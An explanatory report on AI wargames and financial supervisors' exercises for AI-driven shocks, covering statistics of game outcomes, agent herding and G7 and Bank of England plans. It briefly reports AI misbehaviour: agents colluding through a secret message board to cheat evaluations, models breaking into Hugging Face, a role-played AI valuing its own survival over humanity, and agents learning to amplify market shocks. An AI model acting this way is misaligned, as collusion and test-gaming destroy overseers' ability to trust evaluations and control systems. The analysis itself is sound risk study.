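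A session usually has 4 to 12 players and lasts about four hours. Each round covers two years of world politics, and a game often covers 10 to 14 years, or five to seven rounds. A seven-round game leaves at most about half an hour per round.

### Patterns in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied almost 200 hours of play from games held between September 2020 and July 2024. If every session had the usual number of players, about 170 to 520 people took part, counting repeat players each time they played.

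The evidence comes from the game's three senior facilitators. A specialist in elicitation, the structured questioning of experts, asked them what policymakers need to know about the next ten years of AI, which storylines and strategies recurred, and how running the game had changed their own views. The results are therefore the facilitators' reflections on games they ran themselves, not a tally of what players did.

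A race usually developed between the technology companies, with "firms emphasizing safety to governments but often deprioritizing it internally", according to a passage quoted in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, company interests were hard to reconcile with national ones, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

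The racing seen in the game is weak evidence that people would race outside it, because the designers built the game around conditions that resemble a race. Avin and colleagues explain that they made talent scarce to create tension between players. In one version of the rules, a team wins if one of its powers stays three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a transformative technology.

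The companies' double talk about safety is more informative, because no rule requires players to reassure a government and then cut corners. When they do, they show at least that the game's incentives can lead reasonable people to act this way.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as primarily a teaching tool that is also useful for exploring possible futures, because players can try almost anything. They note that supply-chain disruptions and cyber incidents come up often, but that the game's focus on strategy leaves no room to explore them in detail. This is a serious limit for studying interaction failures. The hospital crisis depended on how one supplier filled its orders, a detail that a game about presidents and chief executives would leave out.

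The game's purpose is another reason for caution. The first of CSER's three listed aims is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", especially to government and corporate policy teams and to students. That may be a good reason to run a workshop, but disasters in a game designed to make them feel plausible provide little evidence about the real risk.

The study is also partly dated, because its first games took place two years before ChatGPT came out, when players had to imagine much that has since become ordinary. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a later game in Paris, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced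 chip factories are. He may well have been right, but the link between the ban and an invasion was his opinion, and any players who left believing that export bans risk war had learned it from him.

### The AI 2027 exercise

AI 2027 is a month-by-month forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, published it in 2025 and runs a four-hour exercise for eight to 14 people. Past players include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

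The exercise begins in April 2027 of the forecast. An American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human, and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose this starting point because they consider it the last one they can predict with any confidence.

Steven Adler, in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, describes a game with a dozen players in which he played the AI. He began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, and got an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity if it had to. Each half-hour round covered a few months, during which the AI became more capable at the pace set by the forecast. Adler points out that he could not play a superintelligence properly, since a real one would have better plans than his. The most important role therefore becomes less realistic as the game goes on.

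The AI Futures Project summarises the outcomes without giving numbers. Most runs end with the development of superintelligence. Cyberattacks always occur, some runs include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The AI follows human intentions in only some of the runs.

Superintelligence arrives often largely because the exercise assumes that AI improves at the pace set by the forecast. The exceptions are more interesting, such as a run in which the players playing the AIs refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. These AIs already had goals their makers had not intended, and they had the same fear about their successors that people have about AI. Whether a real AI would reason this way is unknown, but anyone planning for a race should at least consider it.

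The AI Futures Project drew on more than a dozen of its own exercises when it wrote the forecast AI 2027, and the published exercise starts from that forecast. Any resemblance between later games and the forecast is therefore not independent evidence for it.

Other groups have changed the exercise, so their results are hard to combine. The scenario in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, starts in January 2028 with an AI that works like a remote employee. *AGI × Animals Wargame* (2025) describes a team that ran the original once and then rewrote it to explore animal welfare, with players who might influence the direction of the animal movement. Parzival's *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)* announced a version in Munich with ten-minute turns instead of half-hour ones.

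The Munich roles include a "decentralized AI agent ecosystem", the closest any of these games comes to covering interacting agents. But interaction failures are difficult because agents' separate decisions combine in surprising ways. One person playing the whole ecosystem decides what all its agents do together, so that player cannot be surprised by how their decisions combine.

### Why a game cannot give the odds

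A single run can be enough to discover something, such as a response that the organisers had missed. The finding holds even if every other group overlooks that response. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a classification by Bartels that calls games of this kind "innovation" games, as distinct from "system exploration" games, which bring out how experts think a problem works and where they disagree.

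A game can also show that a chain of events is possible, at least for the steps that players decide. If a company team hides a safety problem from its government, people with that role and that information have chosen to do so. Steps that the facilitator decides, such as whether a hack succeeds, show only what the facilitator found believable.

None of this gives the probability of an event in the real world. Suppose Taiwan is invaded in 30% of games that start from a certain situation. If that situation has a 10% chance of arising, the probability of an invasion by this route is 0.10 × 0.30, or 3%. If it has a 50% chance, the probability is 15%. More games would not help to choose between 10% and 50%, because every game starts after the situation has arisen. The 30% also depends on the facilitator's odds, as the Paris game illustrates.

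Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on real conflicts. Experts and novices alike were very bad at forecasting the parties' decisions when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. When people took the roles and interacted, their group decisions matched the actual ones much more often.

That is a good reason to prefer role-play to an expert thinking alone. However, the researchers could check those predictions because the conflicts had real outcomes, and nobody can yet check predictions about a decade-long race to superintelligence. Armstrong also recommended role-play for situations where decision-makers are in conflict. Everybody in the hospital crisis wanted the same thing, so it is unclear how far the evidence applies to interaction failures.

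### Four out of four

Repeated play can at least show how players usually behave in a particular game, if there are enough runs. For example, all four groups in the exercise reported by Smith and colleagues wanted to shut down infected machines, though it is unclear how much a result like this establishes.

Let p be the share of all comparable sessions in which players would show some behaviour. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it in all four is p⁴. When p is 80%, this happens 41% of the time. When p is 50%, it still happens 6% of the time. The conventional cut-off is 5%, so the lowest rate that remains compatible with the result is the one that solves

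p⁴ = 0.05

which gives p = 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. Statisticians call this the one-sided 95% lower bound. Four out of four sounds like "always", but it cannot rule out a behaviour that occurs in slightly less than half of sessions.

The bound falls quickly if there is an exception and rises slowly with more runs:

| Runs that showed the behaviour | Lower bound on its true rate |
|---|---|
| 2 of 4 | 10% |
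| 3 of 4 | 25% |
| 4 of 4 | 47% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 30 of 30 | 90% |
| 43 of 43 | 93% |

Shenk and colleagues ran *Viral Uplift* ten times, which is a real improvement on four. But organisers would need 29 runs without an exception to support a claim that at least 90% of groups would respond in a particular way.

If no group in 30 runs thinks of a certain strategy, the true share of groups that would think of it could still be as high as 9.5%. For rare outcomes, the uncertainty is larger relative to the rate itself. If the "few" AI 2027 games that reached a world war were three out of 30, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 24% of games.

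Organisers can also mislead themselves by looking for patterns after the runs. Suppose a notetaker tracks 20 behaviours, each of which occurs in 47% of sessions. On average, one of the 20 will appear in all four runs by chance. If the report then presents that behaviour as the main finding, the 47% bound is no longer reliable. Organisers can avoid this by writing down the behaviours of interest before the first run.

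### When four runs are really one

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and comparable, but repeated games rarely are. The groups read the same script, often have the same facilitator, and may come from the same circle of people. If the script offers three suspects, every group will discuss suspects. A facilitator who believes that export bans lead to war will make war more likely for every group that bans exports.

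In the extreme case, where the facilitator's habits completely determine the result, four runs with the same facilitator count as only one observation. The lower bound on how common the behaviour would be under other facilitators then falls from 47% to 5%.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Survey statisticians use a rough formula for this problem. If n runs share a facilitator and the correlation between their results is ρ, they are worth about

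n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent runs. Nobody has measured ρ for AI exercises, but even a small value matters. At ρ = 0.1, 43 games with the same facilitator would be worth about eight. More games would help less and less, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten in this example. Intelligence Rising had several facilitators, so its position is better than this, although they developed the game together and presumably share many of its assumptions.

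For teaching, organisers should improve the script after each session, but later groups are then no longer playing the same game. CSER lists five versions of Intelligence Rising, including an online game and a free-form role-play for large groups. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider the game largely consistent over the period they studied, but moving from video calls to in-person play could still affect how readily players make deals.

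### Who plays, and who reads the notes?

One contributor to the online discussion *Wargaming AGI development* argues that military wargames are much better grounded than AI games, which are so speculative, but suggests that many runs with different assumptions might reduce the problem. Avin (2024) responds to a similar worry by comparing role-play with the alternatives. He argues that experts who predict alone do badly because of bias, partial perspectives and feedback they do not see. He considers workshops, scenarios and role-plays perhaps the most promising tools, but only if they are realistic, bring different perspectives together and draw on data.

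Comparing the method with lone experts is fair but sets a low standard, since it can do better than they do and still give misleading answers, particularly if the players already share the organisers' outlook. The Munich event asked players to spend at least ten minutes on the AI 2027 website beforehand, and the Montréal event recommended the same reading. People who spend an evening on such a game are probably more worried about AI than the average official, and they arrive having just read one particular scenario.

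The AI Futures Project's players include people who work at the laboratories in its scenario. This is a strength for the company roles, but it helps less with the Chinese leadership or the American president, who are played by people guessing from outside. Avin and colleagues concluded that the game is more useful when players know more about their roles at the start.

Low stakes are harder to fix, because players' decisions cannot start a real war or lose them an election. There is some evidence that roles affect judgement anyway. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Cyert, March and Starbuck in which people who had the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they had to play. This shows that players take their parts seriously enough to think differently, but not that they think as a real minister would with a career at risk and after three nights without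 sleep.

The interpretation of the results is easier to improve. In the Intelligence Rising study, the people who designed the game also ran it and drew its lessons from their own recollections. A specialist, possibly an outsider, questioned them, but the evidence was still their own judgement. A stronger design would give full notes or recordings of each game to two coders who had not been present. Each coder would separately mark whether the players showed the behaviours on a list written in advance.

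Raw agreement between the coders would not be enough to show that their coding is reliable, because they could often agree by chance. Suppose two coders each mark a race in 90% of games. They would agree in 82% of games by chance (0.9² + 0.1²), so agreement in 90% of games would be only 44% of the way from chance to perfect agreement: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A race would therefore need a precise definition, such as a company releasing a system before finishing a safety test that it had promised to complete.

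Someone other than the facilitator could also settle disputed actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the "white cell" of military wargames, one or more people assigned to adjudicate, which can keep players from distrusting the facilitator. A white cell would be most useful if its members disagreed about AI and had to record the odds of success they gave each action, so that others could see which results depended on those odds.

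Organisers can vary the script to help separate its effect on the outcome from the effect of the players' choices. In one variant of the AI 2027 exercise, an unusually cautious and capable American government led an international pause in AI development, and the humans won easily. In another, China was the cautious power but had too little leverage to obtain a pause, and the AIs won easily. These were single games, so the difference may be due to the players or the dice. If organisers ran each script ten times, with players assigned at random, they could start to tell whether the change in script mattered.

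For interaction failures, the most useful thing to vary would be the cause. Some groups could face an attacker and others the same crisis without one, and all groups would receive the same injects until the second turn.

Organisers should also spread the sessions among several facilitators. Using the formula above with ρ = 0.1, 40 sessions under one facilitator provide as much information as about eight independent runs. Ten facilitators running four sessions each would provide as much as about 31, if the facilitators' results were independent. The number of players and hours would be the same, and the only extra work would be training nine more people to run the game.

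## How do financial supervisors rehearse an AI shock?

In finance, an "AI shock" can mean at least three kinds of crisis. Criminals could use AI to break into banks' computer systems. The share prices of AI companies could collapse and hurt their investors and lenders. Or AI agents that manage money could all sell at once, even though nobody has attacked them and each is doing what its owner wanted. Supervisors have held or scheduled several rehearsals of a cyberattack, and they have included a fall in AI shares in one exercise. They have a research project on the trading agents but have not rehearsed a crisis caused by them so far.

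### What each tool can find

Supervisors have three main tools, which suit different problems:

| Tool | What happens | What it can find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination exercise | Authorities talk through an invented crisis | Missing contacts, unclear powers, conflicting announcements | Whether a bank could really restore its systems |
| Stress test | Firms work out how they would withstand a specified shock | Firms with too little capital, or services that take too long to restore | How firms' responses affect one another |
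| Simulation of trading agents | AI agents buy and sell in an artificial market | Agents that make the same trade, and the effect on prices | What people would do, and how firms' own agents differ |

A capital stress test shows how much money a bank would lose, while an operational stress test shows how long its customers would go without a service. A bank could pass the capital test and fail the operational one, since a week without card payments might cost it little capital but leave its customers unable to buy food.

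Testing firms one at a time can also hide the problem the ECB saw, that its banks' plans might work less well if many banks followed them at once. Suppose 20 funds each plan to raise £1 billion in a crisis by selling government bonds, in a market that can absorb £5 billion a day. Tested alone, each fund can show that it would raise the money within a day, but all 20 together would need four days. A supervisor has to add up the plans to find this out, then tell the firms the result and ask what they would do next.

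The Bank of England has a test for rehearsing an AI shock, the system-wide exploratory scenario. The current one is the second, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

### The G7 drill of May 2026

The G7 Cyber Expert Group coordinates cybersecurity policy for the financial sector across the seven member countries. On 18 May 2026 it held an exercise about a large-scale cyberattack on all seven. Finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market authorities took part, according to the group's *G7 2026 CROSS BORDER COORDINATION EXERCISE (CBCE)* (2026).

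The exercise followed one in 2024 that aimed to help the same kinds of authorities coordinate and communicate during a major cyber incident. The 2026 exercise tested the main improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that earlier simulations and workshops had suggested. Repeating exercises in this way is useful because an authority that revises its plan after one exercise needs another to find out whether the revision works.

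The group has also adopted a long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often and more consistently. Two years is a long gap when staff change jobs and AI models improve within months. Consistency would make the results easier to compare.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the improvements worked. The Bank of Canada published *G7 2026 Cross-Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE)* (2026) on 31 July, more than ten weeks after the event. The G7's public account calls the exercise a success but does not describe any decisions, delays or gaps.

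The published scenario did not include AI. The press release mentions AI only in a list of the group's publications, which includes a 2025 statement on AI and cybersecurity. In that statement, the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) encouraged governments to address new cyber risks from generative AI and AI agents, so the organisers were already familiar with the subject.

The omission may not matter for part of the exercise. If payments stop in seven countries, the authorities need to reach each other and agree on what to tell the public regardless of whether a human or an AI wrote the malicious code. The omission matters more for the pace of the scenario. If AI lets attackers find a new weakness as soon as a bank closes the last one, an exercise with one attack followed by an orderly recovery would be too easy.

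### The response to Claude Mythos

While officials ran the drill, their ministers met in Paris and discussed AI. A few weeks earlier, Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, had alarmed supervisors because of what hackers could do with such models.

Japan's response is unusually well documented. At a meeting on 24 April, the finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told the governor of the central bank and the heads of the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange that the threat was "already upon us", according to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026). In mid-May the agency, which supervises Japanese finance, set up a working group with banks, the central bank, IT companies and Anthropic's Japanese branch (MLex, 2026).

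In Paris on 18 May, Katayama told her G7 colleagues that other companies' models were also advancing fast and called for firms to apply software patches promptly, according to the Financial Services Agency (FSA). The next day, the ministers and central bank governors agreed that their experts should exchange more information and identify good practice. The FSA's *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (2026) names Mythos as a reason. On 22 May, the FSA asked the firms it supervises to take short-term measures against the new threat.

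Other authorities followed during the summer and autumn. MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026) reports that the leaders assigned finance ministers and central bank governors to examine AI in finance. Colliander's *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (2026) reports that the European Union's board for financial risks issued a formal warning in July, and that Sweden's supervisor announced visits to firms in September. The supervisor had surveyed 50 firms by May and found weaknesses in their continuity, crisis and recovery plans.

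The alarm had some basis. Colliander cites an International Monetary Fund (IMF) finding that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, software suppliers had barely managed to repair a flaw before attackers used it. That share had risen by 20 percentage points in a year. Hackers who reportedly used advanced AI tools attacked large South Korean banks and exposed the personal data of at least 140,000 people.

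Installing security patches promptly makes sense for any one bank, but if every bank installs the same patch at once, a fault in it could make them fail together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Waiting a few days to patch reduces this risk but leaves a known vulnerability open.

A supervisor could ask some banks to go first and others to wait a few hours, but would then have to choose which banks stay exposed. A G7 exercise could usefully make players face that choice. Players would not need to know how AI works, and the exercise would show whether supervisors in different countries had given conflicting instructions to the same international bank.

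### The G7 plan for AI exercises

The G7's finance ministers and central bank governors met again on 15 October 2026 in Bangkok, around the IMF's annual meeting. Katayama told journalists that the ministers had approved tabletop exercises on the most advanced AI models, which their deputies had already discussed. Colliander, citing Reuters, writes that the exercises will simulate AI-driven cyberattacks and test how financial authorities respond.

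An official at Japan's finance ministry said the authorities would use the results to check their procedures and revise their crisis manuals. Private financial firms may join, depending on the scenario.

The official communiqué was vaguer. Radiocor's *G7*, an Italian news agency report, quotes a passage stating that the ministers and governors discussed how frontier AI models (the most capable of their time) affect cyber risk and how to strengthen collective preparedness. This is consistent with Katayama's account but is not a commitment to hold an exercise. According to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026), officials had set no date for one by 17 October.

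Kommersant's *Страны G7 проведут ИИ-стресс-тесты для банков* (2026), a Russian newspaper report based on the Financial Times, suggests that the exercises could become the counterpart of the capital tests that regulators introduced after the 2008 crisis. The comparison is generous, because a finance ministry can ignore the notes from a tabletop exercise, while a capital test produces a figure for each bank and a supervisor can order a bank with a poor figure to raise more money.

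Kommersant also quotes the Dutch finance minister, Eelco Heinen, who worried that only a few countries own the technology although it could harm the whole world. His concern bears on who should take part in the exercises. Katayama's plan mentions private financial firms but not AI developers, who were also largely absent from RAND's exercises. Japan's working group, which includes Anthropic's branch, would be a better model for choosing participants.

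The United States will hold the next G7 presidency, and the U.S. Department of the Treasury (2026) says it wants to deepen cooperation through the Cyber Expert Group. Several leading AI developers are American, so the United States may be best placed to involve them.

### Ten banks and one repair crew

Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators worldwide. In August 2026 he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. The FSB (2026) reports that he warned them about frontier AI and cyber risk, and asked for strong response and recovery plans at financial firms and resilience at the outside companies they critically depend on.

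A failure at one of those outside companies can stop many banks at once. This is worse than the same number of stoppages spread over a year, because the banks also depend on the same people for repairs.

Suppose a bank that has lost its systems needs 50 outside specialists for two days to rebuild them, the country has 100 such specialists, and the supervisor requires every bank to recover within three days. A bank that fails alone can meet this deadline with a day to spare. If ten banks fail together, the 100 specialists need ten days to rebuild all their systems. If they repair two banks at a time, only the first two recover within three days, and the other eight miss the deadline.

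Sharing the specialists equally would be worse, because all ten banks would then be down until day ten. The authorities would have to choose which bank to help first, and one that runs payments for several others should probably come before a larger one that does not. Players can settle the order in a tabletop exercise. This would be much harder to do during a real crisis, under pressure from ten chief executives.

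The FSB also reports that Bailey was concerned about investors' growing use of borrowed money in bond and share markets, together with high share prices and optimism about AI. Investors who have borrowed may have to sell quickly when prices fall. If payments fail on the same day, some will be unable to send cash to their lenders and will have to sell even more. An exercise that covers only the cyberattack would leave out these forced sales.

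### Parliament against the Bank of England

Britain has had the most open argument about whether supervisors are doing enough. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. It wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests. Its members pointed to the financial sector's reliance on a few American technology companies, the growth of cyber risk, and the risk that AI trading would amplify herding, where many traders make the same move at once.

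The Bank rejected the charge in a letter that the committee published on 16 April. Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Bank said it was already using scenario analysis and simulations to test AI risks, and studying how AI investment and adoption were changing the financial system. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, wrote that the Bank was also working with foreign counterparts on how AI agents might affect trading. The testing would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

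The two sides partly meant different things by testing. A central bank can learn a good deal about how AI traders might behave by simulating them, without involving any firm. The committee wanted to know whether firms were ready, which requires the firms to take part.

By November the Bank had moved closer to the committee's position on cyberattacks. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), the Bank's 2027 operational resilience stress test will include a frontier AI scenario and examine how individual firms and the whole sector respond and restore services. In December 2026 the financial authorities are due to rehearse how they would coordinate during several simultaneous frontier AI incidents.

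The Bank is also updating CBEST, a programme in which testers imitate real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do. In July it started an information-sharing forum for regulators, the Treasury, the national cybersecurity agency and financial firms with access to advanced models.

Firms seem to agree that the threat is serious. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the cyber abilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. Breeden said in October that banks could no longer assume their defences would withstand AI-driven attacks, according to Colliander, and the Bank has been working with them on plans to recover from severe damage. A stress test suits this concern because it starts from a successful attack and measures the recovery.

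The committee has got less of what it wanted on herding. Bloomberg reported in October, in an article carried by Claims Journal, that turmoil caused by AI was one option for the Bank's next system-wide exercise. It cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said that no decision had been made.

The system-wide exercise now under way includes AI only as an investment. Its scenario is a deep recession after a global supply and geopolitical shock, in which AI companies lose value and AI development slows. Firms have to work out how this would affect their loans and holdings, but they don't have to say what their own AI agents would do.

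### How much do firms already rely on agents?

The Bank's best argument for running simulations before tests is that there may be little to test yet. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, considers the use of AI agents in the most important financial functions limited.

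An October survey by the Bank and the FCA found that many firms use agents, but few give them much freedom:

| How firms use AI agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To support decisions that people still control | 80% |
| To act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| To act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| To act with broad autonomy | 2% |

The figures add up to more than 100% because a firm can use agents in several ways. Each firm counts equally, however much money it handles. If the 2% includes one of the largest traders in a market, its agents could matter more than those of a hundred small insurers. Agents with little freedom can also harm a market, because an agent that may only sell within a fixed limit can still sell at the same moment as all the others.

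Human control also doesn't help much if people usually accept the model's advice. Suppose 50 fund managers consult versions of the same model and each approves 90% of its recommendations. If all 50 get a recommendation to sell, about 45 will sell.

In the summary of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank of England says recent incidents illustrated the difficulty of controlling "both individual agents and multi-agent dynamics". It also says common technologies and providers are connecting the financial system more closely. The Financial Policy Committee accepts that agents could speed up withdrawals and market moves even if each pursues its intended objective, and wants safeguards to grow along with the agents' authority. This position is much closer to the parliamentary committee's view than the April letter was, although the Bank still has no date for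 a test of firms' agents.

### How herding works

Agents can trade in the same direction without copying one another, because they may use the same model, read the same news or follow similar instructions from risk managers. If they start selling, each sale lowers the price, which gives other agents a reason to sell. The same feedback drove the selling in the flash crash of 2010.

In a hypothetical market, a hundred AI agents manage funds of equal size that all hold shares in one company. Each agent sells its whole holding once the price has fallen by a set amount. Each sale lowers the price by another 0.05% of its starting value, so if all the agents sell, the price falls by a further 5% of that value.

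In the first version of the market, the agents' limits vary. One agent sells after a fall of 0.1%, the next after 0.2%, and so on up to 10%. Bad news then lowers the price by 3%. Thirty agents have reached their limits, and when they sell, the fall grows to 4.5%. That takes 15 more agents past their limits, and their sales bring the fall to 5.25%. Seven more sell, then four, then two, then one. The price settles 5.95% down, so the agents have roughly doubled the effect of the news.

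In another version all hundred funds use the same model with the same limit. The table compares the total fall in price for a common limit of 5% and a common limit of 2%:

| Fall caused by the news alone | Varied limits | All limits at 5% | All limits at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95% | 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 3.95% | 2% | 7% |
| 3% | 5.95% | 3% | 8% |
| 4% | 7.95% | 4% | 9% |
| 5% | 9.95% | 10% | 10% |

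The market where every agent has the same 5% limit is the calmest of the three until the news is bad enough to reach that limit. Then every agent sells, which doubles the fall. A supervisor who tested this market with a 4% shock would conclude that AI had made it safer, but a 5% shock would produce a fall two and a half times as large.

The same model can therefore steady a market on ordinary days and make its worst days more abrupt. A single number determines where the jump comes, and the company that chose it may not know how many funds use it.

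Real markets have buyers, and some agents would buy when shares became cheap. Language models also do not follow one fixed limit, so their behaviour would be less regular than in this example. Still, the example suggests that supervisors running a stress test should try many sizes of shock instead of one, and ask firms which models and limits they use before choosing the sizes.

Savings can move in a similar way. Suppose customers have told AI agents to keep £2 billion of a bank's deposits wherever the interest rate is highest, and a rival bank raises its rate. Human savers who moved the money over 20 working days would withdraw £100 million a day, which would give the bank time to raise its own rate or borrow. Agents could withdraw the whole £2 billion within an hour. The bank could be in serious trouble within hours, even though no agent had made an error and every customer would earn more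 interest.

Business Quarter reports that some financial firms already restrict outside agents' access to customers' accounts. This slows such withdrawals but also keeps customers from using an agent they may want. The Financial Policy Committee has found it unclear who would be liable, and who would compensate customers, when an agent's transaction goes wrong. Firms will also need to know which agent started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. A minister's request for that information would be a good inject in an exercise.

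### What have experiments found?

Early evidence is more reassuring than the supervisors' warnings. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a trading game that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had earlier tried with finance professionals. In the basic game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Players take turns. Each gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time, sees what earlier players did, and then buys, sells or does nothing.

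The price starts at 50 and adjusts after each trade. A first player with a good hint values the asset at 70 and buys, and the price rises to 70. If the next player has a bad hint, the two hints cancel out and the asset is worth 50 to that player, who should sell at 70. A player who instead buys because the first one did is herding, and loses money on average because the price has already risen.

The language models made the rational choice in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. The models relied more on their own hints and less on what others had done. However, Hansen and Lee could get the models to herd by explicitly telling them to maximise profit in versions of the game where following others was the profitable choice.

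The models were less inclined than people to imitate others, but this is little evidence about agents that reach the same conclusion separately. The game gives players different hints, whereas trading agents in a real market might all read the same central bank announcement. A hundred perfectly rational agents would then make the same trade without observing one another.

Alejandro Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a fuller artificial market in which language models acted as different kinds of investor. The models followed the strategies in their instructions, and the market produced bubbles as well as sensible prices. Lopez-Lira notes that similar instructions could make agents act alike. If so, buying models from different suppliers would not be enough to prevent this, because funds with the same investment rules would still write similar instructions.

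*Project Logos* (2026) announces that central banks are building their own simulated market, in which language models manage portfolios. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, launched the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on 4 June 2026, seven weeks after lawmakers published Breeden's letter. Logos is probably the main part of the international work she had mentioned.

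The BIS wants to find out what makes the agents act alike, whether they amplify price moves under stress, and which interventions change their behaviour. It will also compare them with simpler agents that follow fixed rules, like those in the invented market above. If markets of rule-following agents crash just as often, the cause is the feedback between sales and prices, and banning language models would not remove it.

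The researchers could separate the causes of similar behaviour by changing one thing at a time. They could give every agent the same model but different instructions, then different models but the same instructions, and then vary how much of the news all the agents receive. Each version would need many runs.

Logos is meant as a proof of concept, and its findings will be limited even if the agents herd strongly. A simulated portfolio manager has no frightened clients and no risk officer who can overrule it. Firms also write their own instructions for their agents, keep them secret and switch models often. Supervisors could make the simulation more realistic by asking large funds to run their real agents in it, which would bring it closer to the stress test that Parliament asked for.

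### Can humans step in?

Breeden doubts that existing rules are enough. She told a European Central Bank forum in Portugal that AI agents "could amplify volatility" and that the Bank of England's frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. She also thought it unrealistic to rely on a human to supervise everything an agent does. If an agent makes 1,000 trades a day and a person needs one minute to check each, the checks take more than 16 hours.

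Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Financial Policy Committee, warned in a 2024 speech called *Monsters in the deep?* that an agent that learns from its own profits might discover that it earns more when markets are in turmoil, and learn to amplify shocks without being instructed to. He recommended testing agents thoroughly, training them to respect market rules, and controlling what they can do once they are trading.

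His concern also shows a gap in the experiments. A language model told to manage a portfolio may behave quite differently from an agent trained on millions of trades to make money, so a simulation of one is weak evidence about the other.

### Attack or interaction?

Most of the plans begin with somebody or something attacking a bank:

| Plan | Status in early December 2026 | What starts the trouble |
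|---|---|---|
| G7 coordination exercise | Held on 18 May | A large-scale cyberattack |
| British industry simulation | Held in October | Disruption at a global cloud provider |
| G7 exercises on AI | Approved by ministers, no announced date | AI-driven cyberattacks |
| Exercise for British financial authorities | Due in December | Several frontier AI incidents at once |
| Bank of England operational stress test | Due in 2027 | A frontier AI scenario, mainly about cyber incidents |
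| Bank of England system-wide exercise | Under way, due to finish in 2027 | A supply and geopolitical shock that also hits AI shares |
| Project Logos | Launched in June | The trading of the agents themselves |

The British industry group's October simulation comes closest to a crisis without a culprit, since a cloud provider can fail by accident. However, it tests shared dependence on a provider, and something in the scenario has clearly failed. Only Logos studies problems that arise even when everything works, and it includes no ministers, supervisors or bank executives.

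The emphasis on cyberattacks is defensible because attackers have already used AI against banks, according to accounts from South Korea, while the use of autonomous agents in important markets is still limited. But an exercise takes months to prepare, and firms may give their agents more freedom before it is ready. Authorities could also cover both dangers in one scenario, in which a hacker plants a false report and agents that have not been hacked respond by selling.

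The G7 drill in May already included the authorities needed to handle an AI shock. A market authority can halt trading, a central bank can lend to firms that need cash, a bank supervisor can see which banks are exposed, and a finance ministry can speak for the government. But they would need a different script. In its first turn, government bond prices could fall by 5% within minutes in all seven countries without any bank reporting a break-in, so a crisis manual that starts with confirming an attack would be of no use.

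Even well-prepared officials could do little in those minutes, because agents can trade faster than authorities in seven countries can arrange a call, so automatic halts would have to stop the fall. The players' hardest decision would be when to reopen the market, since agents that had not finished selling would resume as soon as they could. Someone would first have to ask the funds how much their agents had left to sell and add up the answers. The seven authorities would also have to agree on a reopening time, because if one country reopened early, funds that needed cash would sell there first.

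## Can software agents produce failures that the organisers did not write?

In the exercise with fifty hospitals, the shortage follows from what the author decided beforehand about how much stock each ordering agent wants, how the supplier fills orders and what the forecast contains. The shortage may surprise the players, but not the organisers. If fifty real AI agents placed the orders during the exercise, nobody would know in advance what each would order or what the total would be.

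Agents can act together in ways that nobody planned. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 agents used a secret message board to cheat together on a test, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Those agents were breaking rules, so this was not a failure among agents that each worked as intended. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the incident independently, received more than a thousand transcripts from OpenAI. Organisers who use software agents would have a similarly detailed record of every message.

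### Players, game masters and populations

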